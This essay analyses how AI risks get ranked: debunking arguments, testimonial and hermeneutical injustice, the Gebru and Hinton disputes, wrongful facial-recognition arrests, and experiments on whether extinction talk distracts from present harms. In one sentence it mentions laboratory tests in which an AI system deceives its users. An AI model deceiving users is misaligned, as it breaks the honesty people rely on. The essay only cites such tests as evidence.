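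*Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* comes closer to a fair test because it studies "Cancer Alley", the stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, where industrial pollution is heavy and well documented. It reports that women there saw more danger than men, and Black residents more than white residents. The pollution record makes the lower ratings harder to defend, but it doesn't settle how serious residents should consider the danger.

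Calling a risk "high" is partly a value judgment. Two neighbours might agree that a factory causes one extra death a year in their town, but one calls the risk high because nobody agreed to it, while the other calls it low because road accidents kill more people. They agree on the facts, so better statistics would not settle their disagreement. The Delphi study reduced the role of value judgments by tying each level of harm to figures such as numbers of casualties, although its levels for democracy and discrimination still leave a good deal to judgment.

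Estimates of an unprecedented risk, such as human extinction caused by AI, cannot be checked against a count of past deaths. A critic can still argue that one group's estimate is unreliable because of how its members came to hold it.

### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Arguments of that kind can commit the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor way to learn chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because of the evidence they gathered for it. Similarly, the fact that rich men in California believe a claim about AI is not a good argument against it.

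But some facts about a belief's origins do matter. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence about the temperature of the room, because it would show 20 degrees however hot or cold the room was. Similarly, a sound debunking argument has to show that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no independent evidence for it. Even then, the argument doesn't show that the belief is false, just as the room with the stuck thermometer might well be at 20 degrees.

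Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a large survey about AI and extinction and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that people use vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" to draw attention away from more urgent problems. Even if correct, this complaint is about how people use the belief, and people can use a true belief to distract from other problems. His stronger complaint is that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the imagined AI could do. If the respondents had nothing definite to assess, it is fair to question what their estimates measured.

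An example with invented numbers shows how much a debunking argument can achieve. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI risk is high before you hear from a panel, and you know the panel would have a 95% chance of calling the risk high if it were. How much you should believe the panel when it calls the risk high then depends on its false alarm rate, which is the chance that it would say so even if the risk weren't high.

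Imagine 1,000 risks like this one. On average 100 of them are high, and the panel correctly announces 95 of those. With a false alarm rate of 20%, it also announces 180 of the 900 that are not high. That makes 275 announcements, of which 95 are correct, so after hearing the panel you should put the chance at 95/275, or about 35%. In symbols, where H means that the risk is high and A that the panel affirms it:

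P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / [P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | not H) P(not H)] = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.35

Other false alarm rates give these results:

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the risk is high, after the panel affirms it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 10.5% |
| 95% | 10.0% |

Suppose critics show that the panel's members would nearly always have announced a high risk, because of their friends, their funding or their reading. The false alarm rate is then something like 90%, and the panel's announcement raises your estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. The critics have removed most of the reason the panel gave you for worrying more, but they haven't given you a reason to go below 10%. Your estimate would fall below 10% only if the panel were more likely to announce a high risk when there isn't one than when there is, and hardly anyone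 accuses AI researchers of that.

Someone who thinks the chance is 1% therefore needs an argument for starting at 1%. Debunking can't supply that argument, although it can sometimes cast doubt on the starting estimate too. If you got your 10% from the same forums as the panel, you need another basis for your starting estimate, and the new estimate might be higher.

The middle rows of the table are probably the most realistic. Social position usually influences judgment without fully determining it. In the German survey, experts and the public differed in their level of alarm but largely agreed on which of the 71 developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73. They may have agreed because they had read the same news coverage. Still, showing that a panel leans in one direction does not show that it would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the evidence.

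Shared origins also matter when you count panels. If two independent panels, each with a 20% false alarm rate, both announced a high risk, your estimate would rise from 10% to about 71%. If the second panel merely repeated the first, your estimate would stay at 35%, where the first panel left it. This arithmetic supports the critics' remarks about a closed community, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone in that community is privileged.

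### The same test for critics and companies

If people's careers, politics and rivalries were enough to discredit their beliefs about risk, the critics' beliefs would be discredited too. A scholar who studies algorithmic discrimination chose the subject, probably because it already seemed serious, and now has grants and a reputation that depend on its staying serious. Kahan's theory also applies to the critics. He and his colleagues expected egalitarians to believe readily in dangers from commercial activity, because such dangers justify regulating it. Many of the critics hold egalitarian views, and when they readily dismiss talk of extinction as hype, they also lower the standing of a rival group.

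The origins of a risk judgment aren't enough to settle whether it is right, because the critics can often point to independent evidence. An audit can show that a hiring tool rejects more women than men with the same qualifications, and that result holds regardless of who ordered the audit. The same is true of a laboratory test in which an AI system deceives its users. Neither side has comparable evidence about extinction or the long-run effects of AI on inequality, so origins matter most for those estimates, equally for the critics' and the panel's.

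A person wronged by an AI system also has an interest in how its risks are rated, and perhaps even a claim for compensation. It would be odd to discount their judgment for this reason while ignoring the salary of an expert who rates the same system. It makes more sense to ask how each person's judgment would have differed if the system had worked well.

Playing down risks can help companies avoid regulation and lawsuits. Suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time when the risk is not high and 90% of the time when it is. If you had put the chance of a high risk at 10%, the company's assurance would lower it only to 9.5%. The difference that McClain and colleagues found between university and company experts may reflect this incentive. It may equally reflect what people learn by working inside a company, or the fact that people who distrust companies prefer to work elsewhere.

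A company that warns about its own product is a harder case. If warnings drive customers away, it might issue one 30% of the time when the risk is high and 5% of the time when it isn't, and a warning would then raise your estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to 40%. But if the company gains as much from seeming powerful as it loses from seeming dangerous, it might warn 30% of the time in either case, and a warning wouldn't change your estimate. People who call such warnings honest and people who call them marketing disagree about how often the company would warn if the risk were low. It would help more to see what the company does when a warning would lose it money, such as whether it delays a profitable release after a bad test result, than to speculate about its motives.

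## When testimony about AI harm is unjustly discounted

The critics' third premise is that the people who rank AI risks discount what others tell them. Some discounting is reasonable, because witnesses can be mistaken and evidence can be weak. So a critic who alleges an injustice has to say how it differs from ordinary disbelief. The standard account comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker.

### Fricker's two conditions

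Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, sets two conditions for testimonial injustice. The speaker must receive less credibility than the evidence warrants (a credibility deficit), and the cause must be an identity prejudice, such as one about race, sex or class.

Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a Black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a young white woman. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. In Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has distorted their judgment. A hearer can therefore commit this injustice without malice and without noticing.

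The second condition rules out many ordinary mistakes. Fricker imagines an ethicist who hears a man criticize a theory in her specialism. The ethicist gives his opinion little weight because she found his name on a web page under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor, when he is actually an ethicist too. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and wouldn't call it testimonial injustice even if the web search had been hopelessly careless.

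Fricker also separates systematic from incidental testimonial injustice. Racial prejudice causes the systematic kind because it affects a person in court, at work and in politics. Her example of the incidental kind is a conference where most of the scientists looked down on the few philosophers of science as out of touch. The philosophers suffered a real testimonial injustice, but the prejudice against them didn't extend much beyond the conference. Fricker adds that incidental cases can still ruin someone's career. Many of the people in the dispute about AI who complain that they aren't believed belong to professional groups like these philosophers.

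Luzzi challenges the first condition in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, arguing that a hearer can wrong a speaker while giving them exactly the credibility they merit. For example, an official might ignore a complaint because of the claimant's accent when the complaint happens to be mistaken. If Luzzi is right, showing that a risk ranking is correct doesn't clear its makers of injustice.

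### Quieting and smothering

The American philosopher Kristie Dotson described two ways testimony can be lost before a hearer weighs it: testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering. Quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", as quoted in an interview in The Feminist Wire. Smothering happens when a speaker limits her testimony to what the audience has shown it can understand.

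Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, traces both to "pernicious ignorance", a harmful and predictable ignorance in the hearer. This cause is wider than Fricker's, since a hearer can be ignorant without being prejudiced. One of Dotson's examples comes from the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black woman. A white woman in a library asked Harvin what she was working on, and Harvin said it was about raising Black sons. The woman asked how that differed from raising white sons, in a tone implying that it didn't, and Harvin pretended to be short of time.

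Smothering is hard to detect because it leaves little evidence. If welfare claimants expect officials to treat complaints about an algorithm as excuses, they may report only a late payment, and a panel that later counts complaints about the algorithm will find few. In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson describe smothering as a kind of paternalism, because the speaker limits what her audience can learn, for their own good and without consulting them. That description fits someone who withholds a statistic for fear that listeners will misuse it, but it fits Harvin less well because she mainly wanted to avoid a tiresome conversation.

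### Whether too much credibility is also an injustice

The critics complain that technologists receive too much credibility and others too little. Fricker doesn't usually count excess credibility as testimonial injustice. A patient who overestimates a family doctor's knowledge may burden the doctor, but hardly insults the doctor as a knower. She also rejects the idea that credibility should be distributed fairly, as money might be, because it isn't scarce. She thinks hearers should match their belief to the evidence. She allows one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom people have flattered since childhood until he is too arrogant to learn. In that case, he is the one wronged.

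The philosopher José Medina disagrees, arguing that credibility is comparative and that the jurors in Robinson's trial disbelieved him partly because they trusted the white people in the courtroom too readily. Emmalon Davis has a different objection, that positive stereotypes can wrong the people they seem to favour. For example, a panel on AI might invite one Black researcher and treat her as an authority on what all Black people think. The panel would give her extra credibility because of her race and ignore what she knows as an individual.

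Medina's point holds whenever two witnesses contradict each other. The chances that each is right cannot add up to more than 100%, so a juror who is 80% sure of one can be at most 20% sure of the other. It doesn't hold for the claims that AI discriminates and that AI might cause extinction, because both can be true. A minister could fully believe both, but would have limited time and attention to divide between them.

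### A test for unjust discounting

Four questions help to separate testimonial injustice from ordinary disagreement:

1. Did the hearers hear the speaker?
2. Did they give the speaker less credibility than the evidence warranted?
3. Was prejudice the cause?
4. Would they have believed the same words from another speaker?

The last question mainly helps answer the third, but changing the speaker can also change the evidence. A nurse's report of a dangerous drug error deserves more credibility than a passer-by's, since the nurse knows what the dose should have been. A fair comparison would change the speaker's race or sex and keep their training, access and record the same. Researchers can do this by sending identical letters under different names. Nobody can rerun a single dispute that way, so the answer usually has to come from similar cases and the reasons the hearers gave.

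Fricker describes prejudice as a judgment that resists contrary evidence because the person making it has some emotional stake in it. A hearer who distrusts a witness for having been wrong before isn't prejudiced in this sense, provided that a good record would change the hearer's mind.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Critics most often cite the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on language models. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that in late November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave her a week to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults but told him only to read it aloud to her. By Gebru's account, one listed fault was that the paper was too bleak about the technology.

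Gebru wrote a six-page reply. She then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a handover period. The same day she emailed a list for women at Google's main AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the email to the list. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

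Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave the company's side in a message to staff, which Platformer published with Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru described a longer process in her email, saying that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers.

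Google gave Gebru only a partial hearing, since she could not question the reviewers or learn who they were. It is less clear whether Google underrated the paper. Dean's objections were ordinary academic ones, but one academic quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* found the paper "middle of the road", and many AI researchers saw nothing controversial in it. Dean conceded that it "surveyed valid concerns", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

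That concession raises a difficulty for Fricker's definition, because a company can suppress a warning it believes, and believing it may give the company more reason to do so. Language models were already helping to run Google's search engine, so commercial interest could explain the order without any credibility deficit. The order also covered other Google employees' names, which suggests the company wanted to separate itself from the paper's content, whoever had written it.

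Prejudice may still have affected how Google treated her. In her email, Gebru asked whether reading someone feedback from a confidential document was standard procedure or "just happens to people like me". The answer depends on how Google treated comparable papers by other employees. Google investigated her departure but never released the results. Dean apologized in 2021 for how the company had handled it, and NDTV reported that he planned to clarify the approval process, which is consistent with either explanation.

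Dotson's concept of smothering, in which speakers limit their own testimony, may fit the aftermath of Gebru's exit from Google better than Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits the dispute itself. Simonite writes that the exit showed other corporate researchers that they risked exile by studying AI's social harms. An employee who softened a paper in response would have silenced herself, and there would be no rejected draft as evidence.

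### Hinton's reply

Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. In his answer, Hinton said that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own about machines taking over. He also said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving Google. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-leader, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset that he hadn't spoken out when he had influence there.

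Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had kept silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. He repeated that he thought machines replacing humans was the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

His answer doesn't show a credibility deficit about the facts, because he accepted that the harms Gebru described were real. He disagreed with her about their relative severity. Gebru had made the opposite ranking earlier in her career, when she wrote that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about machines taking over the world. If ranking someone else's concern lower were enough for testimonial injustice, each of them would have wronged the other.

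A stronger complaint is that Hinton compared the two harms without having learned much about one of them. A judgment of severity is also a kind of testimony, and people who study discrimination may know of consequences he had not considered. But that would be ignorance. Calling it prejudice would require evidence that he would have taken the same concerns more seriously from someone else, and his answers to CNN and Rolling Stone don't provide it.

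### Disbelieving a person and believing a score

People subject to automated decisions often have to dispute a score. Rolling Stone describes an older Black woman, under the pseudonym Mellow, who was looking for housing through Los Angeles' Coordinated Entry System, which matches homeless people with places to live. Caseworkers entered her information and told her that her "vulnerability index" score made her ineligible. She appealed several times without success. Then she cornered a city official at a public event, who approved a review, and she got a place.

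The appeals process received her complaints but apparently gave them little weight against the score, and the later review suggests they deserved more. Prejudice is harder to establish, because the caseworkers may have had no opinion of her and simply followed the score. Software has no beliefs about a claimant's honesty, although its designers can build prejudiced assumptions into it. The system's rules seem to have given the score too much credibility and the claimant too little, which is closer to Medina's account than to Fricker's. The case is unusual on the last question, because the same woman succeeded with the same complaint once she found a different hearer. Her route to the official mattered, but the case doesn't show whether a white applicant would have needed it.

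False face matches raise a similar problem with higher stakes. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match and held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking while she was eight months pregnant. A suspect's denial is weak evidence by itself, since guilty people also deny accusations. The weight it deserves against a match depends partly on how often the software is wrong.

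Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial programs misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and that of white men 0.8% of the time. Matching a suspect to a photograph is a different task, but if matching software has a similar gap, an officer who trusts every match equally will trust matches against Black suspects too much. The officer could do this without any prejudice. Fricker's definition would then not cover the injustice, even though the suspects would still face a pattern of disbelief that follows their race.

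### People who warn of extinction

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction also complain that they are unfairly dismissed. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they served technology companies. The title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks the editors ignored this principle and lacked the expertise to dismiss leading scientists in the field.

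Price's main comparison is with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

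Boisjoly's case shows that a credibility deficit can be disastrous even when nothing suggests identity prejudice. NASA was under pressure to launch, and its managers disliked his warning. People died after it was ignored, but ignoring it wouldn't be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because how serious it is to ignore a warning doesn't determine whether ignoring it is unjust.

The *Nature* editorial mostly does not meet the test for injustice either. Those who warn of extinction have been heard in the White House and Downing Street. Price's principle also concerns how to act on a small probability, so an editor could violate it while giving the speakers the credibility they deserve. The suggestion that warnings benefit companies is an argument about interests, which evidence can support or refute.

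Some other dismissals depend on who is speaking. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records one speaker who attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone that people who talk this way worry about nuclear catastrophe because they are wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. Chowdhury's remark is a claim about why people worry, which surveys can test. It becomes prejudice if someone uses it to dismiss an argument without hearing it, but would take the same argument seriously from a poor Black woman.

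Even then the injustice would usually be incidental, like the scientists' disdain for philosophers. Courts and doctors don't generally disbelieve a white male engineer because people mock him as a "doomer", though he may still censor himself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that people could take extinction risks less seriously than they should because they associate them with science fiction, and proposed checking whether AI researchers felt comfortable giving their honest views. That concern was reasonable in 2020, but it has less force now that heads of AI companies warn of extinction themselves.

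### Cremer and Kemp's account of publishing a critique

People inside the field of existential risk have also reported pressure when they criticized it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) questioned the field's methods and called for more diversity in it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, which went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said that some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy, and that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

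Several funders replied under the post to concerns about retaliation. One wrote that the criticism would not count against the critics or their institutions in funding decisions. Another said that whoever predicted retaliation "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund further criticism of the movement's ideas. These were public statements by people whose reputations were at stake, so they are weaker evidence than a record of grants to critics would be. But they count against the claim that the funders themselves had threatened anyone.

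Another commenter thought the paper met most of its hostility because it was poorly argued, covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, like a research agenda. She also complained that reviewers demanded far more proof from her and Kemp than the field had demanded for its own favoured ideas, some of which had almost no peer-reviewed support. This complaint is the most useful part of her account for the test because it compares how similar claims from different sides were treated.

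If the comparison is accurate, Cremer and Kemp suffered a credibility deficit. The most likely cause was their position in an intellectual dispute. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, and she didn't attribute the hostility to her sex or to either writer's nationality. Fricker would probably call this an incidental injustice if reviewers dismissed the two as outsiders or disloyal members. If reviewers merely rated familiar ideas more highly, it was ordinary academic bias.

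The fear of losing money could have distorted the literature even if no funder would have withdrawn funding. Cremer said people had thanked her privately for publishing what they would not dare to write, and she and Kemp had also considered anonymity. This resembles smothering, but Dotson's concept concerns an audience too ignorant to understand the testimony, whereas these reviewers understood the paper and some feared its consequences. The effect on a ranking of risks is similar, since a reader of the published papers would overestimate how far researchers agree.

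### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

People can go unheard even when nobody disbelieves them, if a more dramatic danger takes up all the attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this "distraction" argument, according to which talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives more prominence and letting companies steer discussion towards the future. Each of these effects supports the argument only if it occurs, results from talk of extinction and draws effort away from present harms. Executives who campaign for self-regulation could well draw effort away in this way. But companies also talk a great deal about present harms that threaten their brands, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of diverting attention from such harms.

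Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw the headlines and opening text of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed more in content than in tone.

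Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years and the impact they would have. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument predicts that they would also lower ratings of immediate harms. These were the effects:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
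|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many comparisons made. Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction argument, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which had a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for June, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely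 among people like the June participants.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments don't test much of what concerns the critics. Participants could give both kinds of harm a 9, but an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. Reading five extra headlines also doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about a wrongful arrest, which readers may then never hear of. The participants were members of the public recruited through a survey website, not people who allocate grants, schedule parliamentary hearings or decide which complaints a regulator investigates. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*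 (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulation.

To show that concern about extinction risk crowds out funding for other AI harms, we would have to know where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who switches from malaria nets to extinction risk takes nothing from research on discrimination, but a foundation that moves its existing AI budget might. Timing can rule out some explanations. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 led to the end of Chowdhury's ethics team months before the extinction warnings of spring 2023, so those warnings can't have caused it. Legislative time is probably the best place to look for crowding out, because legislatures can't easily add hours to their calendars, and their records show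 which harms they discussed and whom they invited to speak.

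## How definitions decide which harms count as severe

A panel ranking AI risks can believe every witness and still misjudge the harms, because it has to sort their reports into categories and then decide how bad each category is. Critics of these rankings argue that the usual categories fit badly with what affected people report, and that words like "severe", "existential" and "safety" reflect moral choices that a small group made on everyone's behalf. The first objection draws on Miranda Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice, in which people suffer a disadvantage because shared concepts don't fit their experience.

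### A harm without a name

In 1974 Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell University, where a professor kept putting his hands on her. She could find no way to escape him, so she resigned and applied for unemployment benefits, which New York refused to anyone who had quit entirely voluntarily. As Clanchy (2026) recounts in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, when an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the official rejected her claim. Wood then turned to a women's group run by a former colleague, Lin Farley. The group came up with the term "sexual harassment" for what the professor had done, but it came too late to help Wood get her benefits.

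Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, treats this as an extreme case because Wood could not fully explain the experience even to herself. Fricker attributes this to what she calls hermeneutical marginalization: women had too small a part in the work that produces shared concepts, such as journalism, law, politics and academic research. This can happen without anyone in the room being at fault. The official may have listened with an open mind and still failed to understand, since neither he nor Wood had the concept that would have made her story clear.

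Fricker puts Joe, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, at the other extreme. A religious fanatic is stalking Joe, an educated white man who understands exactly what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. In many cases between these extremes, a group has good concepts that outsiders lack. The children of Caribbean immigrants to postwar Britain, for example, thought of themselves as British citizens, while white Britons were still asking whether to accept or reject them.

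Clanchy turns this into a definition. A person suffers a hermeneutical injustice when they have an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone else but fail because the concepts both people know fit badly, and the bad fit results at least partly from hermeneutical marginalization. A concept fits badly if the listener draws the wrong conclusions from it. Wood could have said that the professor flirted excessively, but the official would probably not have concluded that he had seriously wronged her.

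### When the words already exist

People in dominant positions often ignore better concepts that marginalized people have already developed, and so go on misunderstanding the world. Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, named this willful hermeneutical ignorance. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong to the speaker contributory injustice. Clanchy reads it as having the same structure as hermeneutical injustice but a different cause, the listener's refusal to learn the speaker's concepts or to use them as the speaker does.

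Clanchy's example is Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, about a carpenter recovering from a heart attack. An official assessing his claim for sickness benefit asks whether he can walk unaided, raise his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she decides he is fit for work. She won't listen when he tries to explain his heart condition. They both know the word "disability", but she takes it to mean something visible. Clanchy admits that a more cynical official might understand Blake perfectly and refuse him anyway to save money. That would still be unjust, but the injustice would not stem from how the official understands disability.

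Contributory injustice fits the dispute about AI better than Wood's predicament does, because scholars of algorithmic discrimination who feel ignored seldom lack words for the harms they study. Researchers already write about allocative harm (an unfair share of jobs, loans or benefits), representational harm, surveillance, and the right to contest an automated decision. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) even catalogues the injustices discussed here, including contributory injustice and willful hermeneutical ignorance, and expresses each as a measurable shortfall from an ideal.

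But contributory injustice requires a refusal to learn. A panelist who has read the audits of hiring software and still ranks discrimination below cyberattacks hasn't refused. The charge is more plausible against a panelist who has never looked at the audits even though colleagues keep pointing them out.

A panelist can also know a word and still miss what others mean by it. An engineer may take "bias" to mean a gap in error rates that better data would close, while a claimant may use it to describe losing her flat. If the panelist infers only the gap in error rates, the concept fits badly in Clanchy's sense, and the whole panel could share the misunderstanding without noticing it.

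People subject to AI systems may be closer to Wood's position than the scholars are. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl say a concept goes through three steps: somebody forms it, society takes it up, and individuals apply it to their own lives. They argue that algorithmic profiling makes all three steps harder by isolating people. Farley's group could compare experiences, but someone who sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs can't see what the site shows to others. Milano and Prunkl cite an experiment in which setting a Google profile to "female" reduced the number of advertisements for well-paid jobs. In another case, an American healthcare algorithm assessed patients without their knowledge. It used past spending as a measure of need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

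It is debatable whether these people lack a concept. A woman who never sees the better advertisements probably knows what discrimination is and lacks only the evidence that it has happened to her. Fricker makes the same distinction when discussing postwar British films that left out the Black soldiers of the Second World War. Audiences had all the concepts they needed but didn't know that these soldiers had existed. The distinction matters less for a risk ranking, because the harm produces few complaints in either case.

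Some philosophers worry that attention to concepts distracts from money. David Ludwig argues that institutions may prefer to offer marginalized people recognition because it costs less than material help. Clanchy replies that recognition and material help are often connected, since officials control things people need and release them only to those who can explain themselves. A basic income would have left Wood with nothing to explain to the official. Similarly, a rule that payments continue until a human has reviewed an algorithm's decision would spare a claimant from going without money while she tries to explain a system she has never seen.

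### How many benefit denials equal one death

Even a panel with perfect concepts would have to decide how bad each harm is, and no measurement can settle that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people in the next five years. Suppose also that over the same period automated systems are certain to cause ten million wrongful benefit denials. The disaster's expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths. If w is how bad one denial is, measured in deaths, the denials are worse when:

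10,000,000 × w > 10,000, or w > 1/1,000

The order flips when one denial counts for more than a thousandth of a death.

If the average victim would have lived another 40 years, a thousandth of a death amounts to about two weeks of life. Someone who spent six months without an income and lost her home might gladly have given up two weeks of life to avoid it, but someone whose payment arrived ten days late would not. Some denials also kill, and if one in a thousand did, the denials would cause as many deaths as the disaster, even without counting the hardship. Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and claimants may know some of those facts better than a panel does.

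People could agree on every number in the example and still rank the two harms differently because their values differ. Some people think that no number of lesser hardships can outweigh a death. Others think that a government's wrongs against its own citizens are worse than misfortunes of the same size, or that a million deaths at once are worse than a million scattered ones because they destroy whole communities.

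The Delphi study's rubric contains moral exchange rates of this kind, since it puts $100 billion of losses on the same level as more than a million deaths. Ten million denials that cost claimants $10,000 each would total $100 billion and count as a catastrophe on the financial scale.

Values make less difference as the disaster grows. The next table keeps the ten million denials and replaces the disaster with the extinction of eight billion people, at different probabilities:

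| Disaster | Expected deaths | The denials are worse if one counts for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a million deaths | 10,000 | 0.001 deaths (two weeks of life) |
| 0.001% chance of extinction | 80,000 | 0.008 deaths (four months) |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 8 million | 0.8 deaths (32 years) |
| 1% chance of extinction | 80 million | 8 deaths |

Hardly anyone thinks losing a benefit is worse than eight deaths. A critic who wants to rank the denials above a 1% chance of extinction has to dispute the 1% or reject ranking risks by expected harm. If the chance were 0.001%, people with ordinary moral disagreements could reasonably rank either one higher.

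### How values enter estimates of likelihood

Values influence judgments of likelihood too, though less directly than judgments of severity, since the probability of a disaster doesn't depend on how much anyone would mind it. Philosophers of science call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't manage this danger without judging how bad each mistake would be. For example, they should require stronger evidence to declare a drug free of a lethal dose of poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles free of defects.

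The reasoning can be made exact. Let p be the probability that an AI system is doing harm, M the cost of missing a real harm, and F the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the harm has an expected cost of p × M, and treating it as real has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is therefore better to treat the harm as real when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for declaring a harm is a 50% probability that it exists. If missing the harm is 19 times worse, the threshold falls to 5%. A regulator who wants to be 95% sure before calling a benefits algorithm discriminatory is treating a false alarm as 19 times worse than a missed harm, though few regulators would say so openly.

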